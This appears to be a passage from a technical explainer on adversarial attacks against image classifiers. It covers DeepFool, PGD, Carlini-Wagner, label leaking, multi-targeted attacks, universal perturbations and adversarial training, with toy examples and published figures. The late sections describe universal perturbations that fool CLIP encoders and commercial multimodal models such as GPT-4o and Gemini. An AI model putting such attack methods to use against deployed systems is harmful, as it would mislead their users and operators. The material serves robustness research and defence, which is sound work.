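However, a third class can keep the attack from reaching its target. If the image is (0.6, 0.24), the same step brings A's score down to C's score of 0.9, but B scores 0.96, so the classifier chooses B. DeepFool normally computes its steps from the gap between the scores of the target and the original class. That gap is now zero, so the attack stalls with the image labelled B instead of C. Comparing the target with the current highest-scoring class would avoid this.

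### When the label is wrong

Suppose the dataset labels the toy image B, but the model predicts A. PGD raises the loss for B by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second. With a budget of 0.15, it ends at (0.75, 0.05), deeper into A's region. The optimisation has worked, raising the loss for B from 1.57 to 2.38, but it has also raised A's probability from 0.56 to 0.72 and roughly doubled the L2 distance to the nearest boundary, from 0.2 to 0.41.

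PGD behaves the same way whether the dataset label or the model's prediction is wrong. If the image belongs to B, the model has already misclassified it, and PGD makes the model more confident in its mistake. DeepFool moves the image away from A and across the nearest boundary, in this case into B, so its perturbation corrects the mistake. The result of Carlini-Wagner depends on the target. With target A and κ = 0, the penalty is already zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. With target C, it moves the image from one wrong class to another.

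This affects average perturbation sizes but not robust accuracy, which counts an image as an error if the model misclassifies it before the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, and their CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the ImageNet images, so that share of the perturbations in its average measures the distance from a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner point out that their attack on the easiest wrong class needs no change when the model is already wrong.

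### Label leaking

An attack that uses the true label can give that label away. Kurakin and colleagues discovered this when they trained ImageNet networks partly on one-step adversarial images. One network learned from FGSM images, which they computed from the true label. Another learned from images that took a single step towards the class the model considered least likely. They then tested each network with the attack it had been trained on, using budgets on the 0–255 scale:

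| Attack in training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. At ε = 8, the attack corrected the model's answer on at least 12.1% of all images, which is more than half of its original errors. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They believe that a single step computed from the true label leaves a simple, predictable pattern, and that the network learns to read the label from it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied, so it matters much less for PGD.

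The effect had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was small. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier MNIST network trained on FGSM images and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

For testing, they recommend replacing the true label with the predicted one. The two labels differ only when the model is wrong, so this changes the perturbation only for images the model misclassifies. It stops the attack from revealing the true label for those images, but it doesn't make a one-step attack stronger on the rest.

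The predicted label worked badly in training. The following results are for FGSM images made with the true label at ε = 8, after 90,000 training steps:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

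Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend training with random or least likely targets. Even networks trained this way show traces of label leaking when the test attack uses the true label. With random targets, accuracy under FGSM rose from 73.0% at ε = 2 to 76.5% at ε = 8, although a larger ε should lower accuracy.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking in networks whose training images were made without the true label. It suggests that training on one-step attacks changes the shape of the loss, so that for some small budgets a step along the original gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. Unlike the idea of a learned pattern, this explains why label leaking can occur when the training images contain no hidden label.

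### How the target changes the size of the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner measured how much harder some targets are than others. These are the average L2 sizes for their attack on ordinary networks:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely class) |

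The hardest target class needs a perturbation about twice as large as the easiest on MNIST, three times as large on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. The range may be wide on ImageNet partly because it has 1,000 classes, so some are likely to be close to the image and others far away. The difference is even greater under L0, where the ImageNet attack changed an average of 48 pixels without a target and 5,200 when targeting the least likely class.

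The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images count as zero in the easiest-target column. Without them, the average would be about 0.21. Carlini and Wagner avoided this on ImageNet by using only images that the network classified correctly. But they write that they approximated the easiest and hardest ImageNet cases by trying 100 random classes. A sample that size would miss the easiest class about 90% of the time, so 0.32 is probably higher than the true minimum.

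Weak attacks often cannot reach a chosen target. Carlini and Wagner gave FGSM the perturbation size that worked best for each image. On MNIST, it reached the easiest target for every image, a random target for 42% and the hardest target for none. On ImageNet, it reached a random target only 2% of the time. A single step can leave the original class by crossing any of several boundaries, but its path may never enter the target's region. Iterative FGSM, which can change direction between steps, reached even the least likely ImageNet class for 98% of images.

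The least likely class is not always the hardest target. In the toy case, B has the lowest probability, at 0.21, but its boundary is the nearest.

### Trying several targets in turn

An untargeted attack has to succeed against only one class, so it might seem wasteful to aim at several separately. But untargeted PGD can spend its whole run pursuing a class that is out of reach. Gowal and colleagues therefore proposed MultiTargeted, which runs PGD with a different target at each restart and maximises

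Z_t(x) − Z_y(x)

The attack as a whole is still untargeted, since any wrong label counts as a success.

On the toy classifier with a budget of 0.15, PGD with the margin loss succeeds from only 42% of random starts, because it often moves toward C instead of B. If the loss contains only the gap between B and A, every start leads to (0.45, 0.35), where the model predicts B. Running PGD once for B and once for C therefore always finds the adversarial example.

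Gowal and colleagues prove that, for any linear model with C classes, C − 1 runs of gradient ascent, one for each wrong class, always find the highest value of the margin loss within the budget. Each run increases the gap between a wrong class's logit and the true class's logit. This gap is linear in the pixels, so the run cannot get stuck below its highest value. The margin loss is the largest of these gaps and can have several separate peaks, so a single run on it can stop at a lower one. The proof also covers deep networks that are linear throughout the budget, but it doesn't cover curved networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct examples in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed.

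Their experiments fit this pattern. They gave both attacks the same number of gradients and tuned ordinary PGD for each model, while MultiTargeted kept fixed settings. The table gives accuracy under attack for three networks trained to resist it:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, another training method, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
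| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear around the test images, but the MNIST network was not. When the loss is curved, trying more starting points with a single loss can help more than changing the target.

The choice of attack can also change the result of a comparison between models. An ImageNet network with extra denoising layers appeared to differ in robustness from a standard one when tested with ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted.

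Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on many more defences. They ran their improved version of PGD against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, and compared the results with those from five untargeted restarts. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 percentage points. For FAB, their minimum-norm attack, the targeted version did better in 29 of 32 cases. On MNIST the untargeted attacks usually did better. Nine runs take more computation than five, so the comparison somewhat favours the targeted attacks.

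Choosing a target class also saves computation when there are many classes. Untargeted FAB, like DeepFool, needs a gradient for every class at each step, while the targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and the target.

With 1,000 classes, running a full attack toward each one usually takes too much computation, and the highest-scoring classes are not always the best targets. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks classes by DeepFool's estimate of the distance to each boundary. (The paper's formula for the best target omits the absolute value around the score gap, so taken literally it would select the farthest boundary.) MALT computes these estimates once, at the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring classes, then targets the nine with the smallest estimates. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, MALT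 succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

Such cases are rare. On five robust ImageNet networks, MALT lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack, or one to three images out of 5,000. It was about five times as fast, mainly because it runs only targeted PGD and leaves out AutoAttack's three other attacks. Melamed and colleagues count up to 1,900 passes through the network per image for MALT. They count 9,727 for AutoAttack, including 1,800 for targeted PGD.

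## How does a universal perturbation differ from an image-specific one?

An attacker computes a universal perturbation from a set of training images and can then reuse it on new ones without further computation. With DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each image. However, a universal perturbation usually has to be larger than an image-specific one, and it still fails on some images.

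### The definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation v by two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

P( ŷ(x + v) ≠ ŷ(x) ) ≥ r

The probability, taken over images x from some distribution such as natural photographs, is the fooling rate, meaning the share of images whose predicted label changes. The attacker wants a rate of r. (Their paper uses ξ for the size limit and δ for 1 − r.) The formula does not include the true label, so a perturbation that corrects a mistake also counts as a success. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural fooling rate at which a perturbation becomes universal.

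Any universal perturbation v within the size limit is also a candidate for each single image, so a perfect image-specific attack with the same limit would fool every image that v fools, and usually more. Attackers compensate by making universal perturbations larger. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal perturbations for ImageNet typically have an L∞ size of 10 on the 0–255 scale, while an image-specific attack often does considerable damage with a size of 2.

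### Two images and one perturbation

The toy classifier scores classes A, B and C as 3x₁, 4x₂ and 0.9. The image used so far, (0.6, 0.2), gets label A. A second image, (0.3, 0.6), scores 0.9, 2.4 and 0.9, so it gets label B.

Before the extra 2%, DeepFool moves the A image by (−0.12, 0.16) and the B image by (0.18, −0.24). These perturbations point in opposite directions and take both images to the same point, (0.48, 0.36), where A and B tie. Neither perturbation works on the other image. For example, adding (−0.12, 0.16) to the B image widens B's lead over A from 1.5 to 2.5, and enlarging the perturbation widens it further.

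The perturbation v = (−0.31, −0.385) works on both:

| | A image | B image |
|---|---|---|
| After adding v | (0.29, −0.185) | (−0.01, 0.215) |
| Score of A | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Score of B | −0.74 | 0.86 |
| Score of C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding v moves both images into C, because it darkens both pixels until C's constant score is the highest. Two pixel values fall below 0, but clipping them to 0 changes neither label. The length of v is 0.49, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for the image-specific perturbations. Any single perturbation shorter than 0.48 fails on at least one of the two images, so v is close to the shortest that works on both.

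The same v also works on images that weren't used to choose it. It sends an image to C whenever both pixel values are below 0.61. A brighter image such as (0.9, 0.2) keeps its label.

### The 2016 algorithm

The algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds v up from DeepFool steps:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next training image xᵢ. If the model's label for xᵢ + v already differs from its label for xᵢ, skip the image.
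3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from xᵢ + v to find a small step Δv that changes the label.
4. Add Δv to v, and project the result back to size ε if it is too large.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop if it has reached r, and otherwise make another pass.

With the two toy images, an L2 limit of 0.5 and DeepFool's extra 2% on every step, the algorithm takes two passes:

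| Pass | Image | Step | v after the step | Label of A image | Label of B image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.122, 0.163) | (−0.122, 0.163) | B | B |
| 1 | B | (0.308, −0.411) | (0.186, −0.248) | A | A |
| 2 | A | (−0.496, 0) | (−0.310, −0.248) | C | B |
| 2 | B | (0, −0.129) | (−0.310, −0.378) | C | C |

In the first pass, the step for the B image undoes the step for the A image. In the second pass, v has already pushed the A image so far from B that C's boundary is now the nearest, and after that the steps for the two images no longer conflict. The algorithm ends very close to the v given above, even though C was not set as a target.

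The loop is not guaranteed to converge, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. In the toy case, it would run forever with a limit of 0.4, because no perturbation that small can fool the classifier on both images. Shafahi and colleagues' reprint of the algorithm reverses the test in step 2, so DeepFool runs only on images whose label has already changed. If this version were followed literally, v would stay at 0.

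The algorithm looks for a perturbation within the size limit and does not try to find the smallest. The result also depends on the order in which it processes the images. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images five times and got five perturbations with a similar texture but very different directions. The cosine between any two was at most 0.1, which means an angle of at least 84 degrees.

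### Results on ImageNet

For each of six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. They then added it to the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not seen. These are the fooling rates on the validation images, with sizes on the 0–255 scale:

| Network | L2 size 2,000 | L∞ size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
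| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on the training images were within 2.4 percentage points of those on the validation images, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. Far fewer training images are enough for a weaker effect. With 500 images, or one for every two classes, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images.

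The universal perturbation had an L2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the average image's norm of around 50,000. DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet averaged 0.27%, so the universal perturbation was roughly 15 times as large, though still hard to see.

The perturbations also carried over to other networks, though less well than to other images. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, and the one for GoogLeNet on 39% to 46%.

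Further training on perturbed images helped only a little. The team trained VGG-F for five extra epochs, with one of ten universal perturbations added to half of the images, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of this procedure, the rate was 80.0%.

#### Dominant labels

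Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also examined which labels GoogLeNet gives to perturbed images. They drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster pointed to a single label. Most of the images received one of these few dominant labels, as with C in the toy case. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

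In a linear classifier with two classes, adding a universal perturbation v changes every image's score by the same amount, w·v, where w is the classifier's weight vector. If the change is negative, only images with a positive score can switch class, because the rest move further from the boundary. The fooling rate therefore cannot exceed the share of images in the larger class, however big v is. With 1,000 classes, a perturbation that pushes every image into one class can in principle fool almost all of them.

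### Universal versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool handles one image at a time, which makes the 2016 algorithm slow. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with the fixed-budget problem that PGD solves, averaged over N training images:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ) subject to ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε

At each step, the attack adds the same perturbation v to a batch of images, averages their gradients, moves v in the resulting direction and projects it back into the allowed set. This is PGD with the batch's average gradient in place of a single image's.

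The gradient of the loss is (−1.31, 0.83) for the toy A image and (0.46, −1.23) for the toy B image, so PGD would move them in opposite directions. The average gradient is (−0.42, −0.20), so a sign step darkens both pixels. Each image's gradient has its largest entry in magnitude at the pixel that supports the image's own class, so averaging mainly lowers A and B together. After eight L∞ steps of 0.05, v is (−0.4, −0.4) and both images are in class C.

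Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so when a perturbation is optimized over many images, one badly misclassified image can dominate the average while the others keep their labels. This problem does not arise with a single image. To prevent one image from dominating, Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a constant β, beyond which the image contributes no gradient.

They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy, using 5,000 training images and a budget of 8/255. Perturbations computed with Adam, momentum or PGD's sign steps cut test accuracy to between 13.1% and 13.8%, but plain gradient steps cut it only to 42.6%. On ImageNet, the method was 13 times as fast as the 2016 algorithm and cut several networks' accuracy to below 20%.

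The Carlini-Wagner margin loss works in the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, averages it over batches of 32 images and minimises it with Adam. They kept only the loss from the original attack. Their version sets a fixed limit on the perturbation's size instead of adding the size to the loss, so there is no constant c to search for. At an L∞ size of 10, they report fooling rates of 88.9% on GoogLeNet, 94.3% on VGG-16, 95.0% on VGG-19 and 90.1% on ResNet-152, which is 6 to 17 points above the 2016 results. Part of the gain may come from how they count, because they describe their rate as the share of misclassified images, which would include those the network already got wrong without the perturbation.

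### Labels at the time of computing and of use

Applying a universal perturbation requires no label, no gradient and no access to the model, but computing one does require labels. The 2016 algorithm needs predicted labels but not true ones, because it compares the model's prediction for each training image before and after adding v. The PGD-style version uses a label in the training loss, normally the true one.

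Universal perturbations therefore also involve labels. Unlike image-specific ones, they use the labels of the training images, and the attacker finishes using these before the image under attack appears.

Whether a perturbation depends on the image is also a separate matter from whether it depends on the label. Researchers have built several kinds that depend on a class but not on the individual image:

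| Perturbation | Works on | Labels used to compute it | Label needed to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, PGD | One image | That image's predicted or true label, or a target | None, but a new image needs a new computation |
| Universal | Most images | Predicted or true labels of the training images | None |
| Targeted universal | Most images | The target label | None |
| Class-wise | Most images of one class | True labels of the training images | The image's class |
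| Class-discriminative | Most images of chosen classes | True labels of the training images | None |

#### One perturbation per class

A single universal perturbation does not affect all classes equally. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, added one with a budget of 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-18's overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 20.9%, but its accuracy on birds did not fall. A likely reason is that the perturbation made the model label most images "bird", which was already the correct label for pictures of birds.

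They then computed ten perturbations, each from the images of one class. Each perturbation reduced accuracy on its own class to around 10% or less, but it also fooled the network on many images from other classes.

Benz and colleagues do not consider these perturbations usable as an attack, because the attacker would have to know an image's class to pick the right one. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) describes a use that doesn't require knowing the image's class. An attacker who wants the network never to output a certain class can add that class's perturbation to every image.

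#### Perturbations that spare some classes

In the toy case, adding (−0.31, 0) changes the classifier's label for the A image to C and leaves its label for the B image as B. The attacker can add it to both images without knowing which is which. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, call this kind of perturbation class-discriminative. They wanted an attack less conspicuous than one that causes errors on every class.

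A perturbation computed only from images of the chosen classes also affects other classes. One made from five of CIFAR-100's 100 classes lowered accuracy by 63.2 points on those five and by 53.7 points on the other 95. Zhang and colleagues therefore fill half of each batch with images from the chosen classes and half with other images. One loss moves predictions on the first half away from their labels, and another keeps predictions on the second half the same. This reduced the accuracy drop on the other classes to 17.3 points, but it also reduced the drop on the chosen classes to 48.8 points.

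Some classes are much easier to target selectively than others. On ImageNet with an L∞ size of 15, a perturbation for three kinds of aircraft cut ResNet-152's accuracy on them from 86.0% to 7.3%, while accuracy on everything else fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. A perturbation for a group of space-related objects on VGG-16 affected other classes almost as much as its targets, lowering accuracy by 20.0 points on the targets and 18.5 points on the rest.

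*CD-UAP* does not specify which class the perturbed images should be misclassified as. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) computes a perturbation that moves images from a chosen source class to a chosen target class.

#### Targeted universal perturbations

A targeted universal perturbation is meant to make the model output the same label t for almost any image. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) states the condition as ŷ(x + v) = t for a sufficiently large set of images, with v inside the usual size limit. The computation is the same as described above, except for the loss. Park and colleagues, for example, minimise the average cross-entropy for the target label.

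The training images' own labels drop out completely, so the images can come from anywhere. The margin-loss study by Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from ImageNet photographs and from three unrelated collections, then tested them on ImageNet. This is the share of images that received the target label, averaged over eight targets:

| Training images | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
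|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| COCO, everyday objects | 59.8% | 75.1% | 65.7% |
| Places365, scenes | 60.0% | 73.4% | 62.5% |

The choice of photographs made almost no difference. But plain white images and random noise gave worse perturbations, so the training images have to look something like photographs.

A targeted universal perturbation is much less likely to produce its target class on a second network than to cause some error there. A perturbation that made VGG-16 output "sea lion" for 82.9% of images caused errors on ResNet-152 for 36.7%, but produced "sea lion" for only 0.01%. The exception was the closely related VGG-19, which classified 13.7% of images as sea lions.

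### Why universal perturbations exist

There is no obvious reason why one direction should lead out of thousands of different decision regions. If the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would be no better than random noise. In d dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so it needs a length of about √d · ‖r‖ to travel a distance ‖r‖ towards the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times that of their universal perturbation.

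"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports that, at an L2 size of 2,000, a universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of validation images, while random noise fooled it on 10%. The paper also tested DeepFool and FGSM perturbations, each computed for one randomly chosen image, then enlarged and added to the others. Both did far worse than the universal perturbation at comparable sizes, so enlarging a perturbation made for one image is not enough to produce an effective universal one.

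Adding up the DeepFool perturbations of all the training images also did much worse. In the toy case, the two perturbations sum to (0.06, −0.08), which changes neither label. The 2016 algorithm avoids this cancellation because it computes each step from the image with v already added.

#### A subspace of boundary directions

To find out how similar the boundaries are, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a minimal perturbation for each of many validation images and scaled them all to length 1. A minimal perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so each vector shows which way the boundary faces near its image. They then computed the singular values of a matrix of these vectors, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a series of perpendicular axes. The singular values fell quickly, unlike those of random vectors, so the boundary directions lay mostly along a few axes.

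The first 100 axes span a tiny part of a space with about 150,000 dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 in this subspace fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as a random vector in the full space. The boundaries near different images therefore share directions, which explains why 500 training images can produce a fairly general perturbation.

The subspace explains only part of the effect: it accounts for a fooling rate of 38%, while the algorithm reaches 85% by choosing a particular direction. In the toy example, the DeepFool perturbations for the two images lie on a single line, a one-dimensional subspace, yet every vector on that line fools the classifier on at most one of the images. Singular values ignore the sign of a direction, but the sign affects whether a perturbation fools the classifier. A universal perturbation needs a direction that works with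 the same sign for most images, and a shared destination helps with this.

#### Curvature

Another explanation is the shape of the boundaries. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-workers later proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries meet certain curvature conditions. Benz and colleagues summarise the cause as positive curvature, where the boundary bends towards the image.

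Recent measurements only partly fit this theory. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the closest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. In an ordinary network, the boundaries near the images had negative curvature on average, so they tended to bend away from the images. But every boundary point also had directions with positive curvature, and the theory requires only that many images share some of these directions.

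Paiton and colleagues found that a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions was enough to change the label of every image the ordinary network had classified correctly. The boundary was also close in random directions between the 50 axes. If dozens of different directions can change each image's label, it is less surprising that one direction can work for many images. However, they did not test whether different images share their directions.

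### What the network sees in a universal perturbation

An image-specific perturbation can exploit the content of its image. A universal one has to work on any image, so the network should react to it even on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing the network's logits for the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They treated each set of 1,000 class logits as a vector and measured how strongly the sum's vector correlated with each of the other two.

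The method was first checked on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, with the two photographs in each pair added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases that photograph had the higher correlation.

They then added a universal perturbation for "sea lion" to a photograph and gave the result to VGG-19. The logits for the combined image correlated with those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph, although a person would have seen only the photograph. An untargeted universal perturbation showed the same pattern less strongly. With an image-specific PGD perturbation, by contrast, the photograph had the greater influence on the logits, and the network responded to the perturbation alone much as it would to noise.

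From this, they conclude that universal perturbations are features of the target class and that images act as noise on top of them. The published plots show one photograph and one target, and a supplement gives further examples. The success with unrelated training photographs also supports the idea.

Park and colleagues asked a related question, which is how much a perturbation reveals about the class it aims for. They took images from ten broad ImageNet classes, gave each image a random target, added a perturbation towards that target, and relabelled the image as the target. A dog with a perturbation towards "bird" became a training example for "bird". The perturbation was then the only connection between an image and its new label. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels:

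| Perturbations in the training images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Image-specific | 74.5% |
| Universal | 23.2% |
| (Guessing) | 10% |

Image-specific perturbations evidently contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class, too faint for a person to notice but sufficient for a network to learn from. Universal perturbations contain much less of this signal. The trained network's accuracy fell from 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Accuracy was still only 23.9% when the images all came from a single source class, so the loss comes from having to work on many images rather than many classes.

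The two studies measure different things, which is why one finds strong features in universal perturbations and the other finds a weak signal. A universal perturbation can very reliably trigger a network's "sea lion" response with a pattern that is of little use for recognising actual sea lions.

Universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than image-specific ones. When Park and colleagues magnified universal perturbations, they could make out birds, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars. The patches with the clearest shapes fooled the network most often. Universal perturbations also still worked to some extent after being shifted sideways or up and down. Image-specific perturbations looked like noise, and shifting them by more than eight pixels reduced their success to chance.

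Park and colleagues' universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks than image-specific perturbations did, but Shafahi and colleagues list good transfer between models among the strengths of universal perturbations. The findings probably differ because Park and colleagues counted only images that received the target label, which the "sea lion" results show is much harder than causing any error.

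### Universal perturbations against newer models

Universal perturbations remain weaker than image-specific ones against networks trained with newer methods. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested ResNet-50 networks that had mostly learned from unlabelled images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by between 54% and 64% of its original value under image-specific attacks, and by between 38% and 50% under universal ones. These figures are averages over several attacks of each kind, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

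Training against image-specific attacks should also protect against universal ones of the same size, because an image-specific attack could choose any universal perturbation. The CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues support this. A network trained on PGD images classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 86.1% with a universal perturbation, compared with 95.2% and 9.2% for an ordinary network. Training only against universal perturbations took less computation than PGD training and gave higher accuracy on both clean and perturbed images, at 93.5% and 91.8%.

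Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing the image with the class names, and many models that answer questions about images use a CLIP encoder to process them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation with an L∞ size of 12/255 that works on CLIP encoders the attacker has never accessed.

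Huang and colleagues' method needs no class labels, not even predicted ones. An encoder turns each image x into a vector, and the attack looks for the perturbation v that makes the vector of x + v as different as possible from that of x. To make the result general, they drew on 64 public encoders but used only 16 at each step, favoring those that the current v fooled least.

On nine other encoders and eight datasets, the perturbation removed 75.6% of the original accuracy on average, and 63.4% on ImageNet. At the ImageNet rate, a model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 26%. With a single encoder in place of the 64, the average loss was 48.4%. These percentages are relative losses in accuracy, not fooling rates, so they are not comparable with the 2016 figures.

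The same perturbation also disrupted image-captioning models, lowering a standard caption score on COCO images by 64.1% for BLIP2 and 29.6% for LLaVA-7B. Magnified, the perturbations look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. People therefore can't reliably tell why a universal perturbation works from what they recognise in it.

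CLIP also lets an attacker specify the target class in words. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes a universal perturbation from a text description of the target class, descriptions of the other classes and a public set of unrelated images. The perturbation makes various other models classify many images as the target. This kind of transfer had almost completely failed when the target was "sea lion".

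*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) applies targeted universal perturbations to commercial models that handle both images and text. Earlier attacks on these models were mostly image-specific. It reports success rates on new images 23.7% higher on GPT-4o and 19.9% higher on Gemini 2.0 than the best earlier universal attack, though both models are now several generations old. One difficulty it describes is that a universal perturbation has to work on every image, so it can't match details of a particular image to details of the target, as an image-specific attack can.

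## What is each attack used for?

Researchers use PGD mainly for adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify attacked images correctly. They use DeepFool to measure how far images lie from a decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack to check whether a proposed defence works.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

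minimise over θ: E[ max J(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Problems of this form go back to work the statistician Abraham Wald began in 1939. If the true minimum is close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget can fool the network, whatever attack produces it. A low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee this, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum.

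Training repeats these steps for every batch of images:

1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run several steps of PGD against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked images.
4. Update θ with that gradient, as in ordinary training.

One random start per image is enough, because the image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

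In the toy classifier, suppose training can adjust the weights 3 and 4 in Z_A = 3x₁ and Z_B = 4x₂. For the clean image (0.6, 0.2) with label A, the gradient for these weights is (−0.26, 0.04), so ordinary training mostly raises A's weight. With a budget of 0.15, PGD moves the image to (0.45, 0.35), where the gradient is (−0.28, 0.14). Adversarial training, which uses this attacked image, therefore lowers B's weight more than three times as fast as ordinary training. After one update with a learning rate of 0.3, the weights are 3.085 and 3.959, and the model classifies even the attacked image as A. The same update on the clean image gives 3.079 and 3.988, and the attack still succeeds.

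#### Why the gradient at the attacked image works

Danskin's theorem justifies treating the worst perturbation as fixed in step 3, even though it changes with the parameters. If a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, the gradient of that maximum with respect to θ equals the gradient of J(x + δ*, y) with δ* held constant. The theorem requires the loss to have a gradient with respect to θ that is continuous in both θ and δ.

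Deep networks do not meet this condition exactly, because common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have points where the gradient does not exist. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on one of these points. PGD also finds only a local maximum, but they argue that this is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still makes progress against the perturbations in that region.

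They also state that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it. For example, if two perturbations have losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ, the worst-case loss is 1 + |θ|, so a step in either direction from θ = 0 raises it. Exact ties should be rare, but near-ties may be common, since PGD finds many different perturbations with almost the same loss. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is better evidence for the method than the proof.

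#### The cost

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with seven steps therefore needs eight pairs of passes per parameter update, while ordinary training needs one. With the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, it needs 41.

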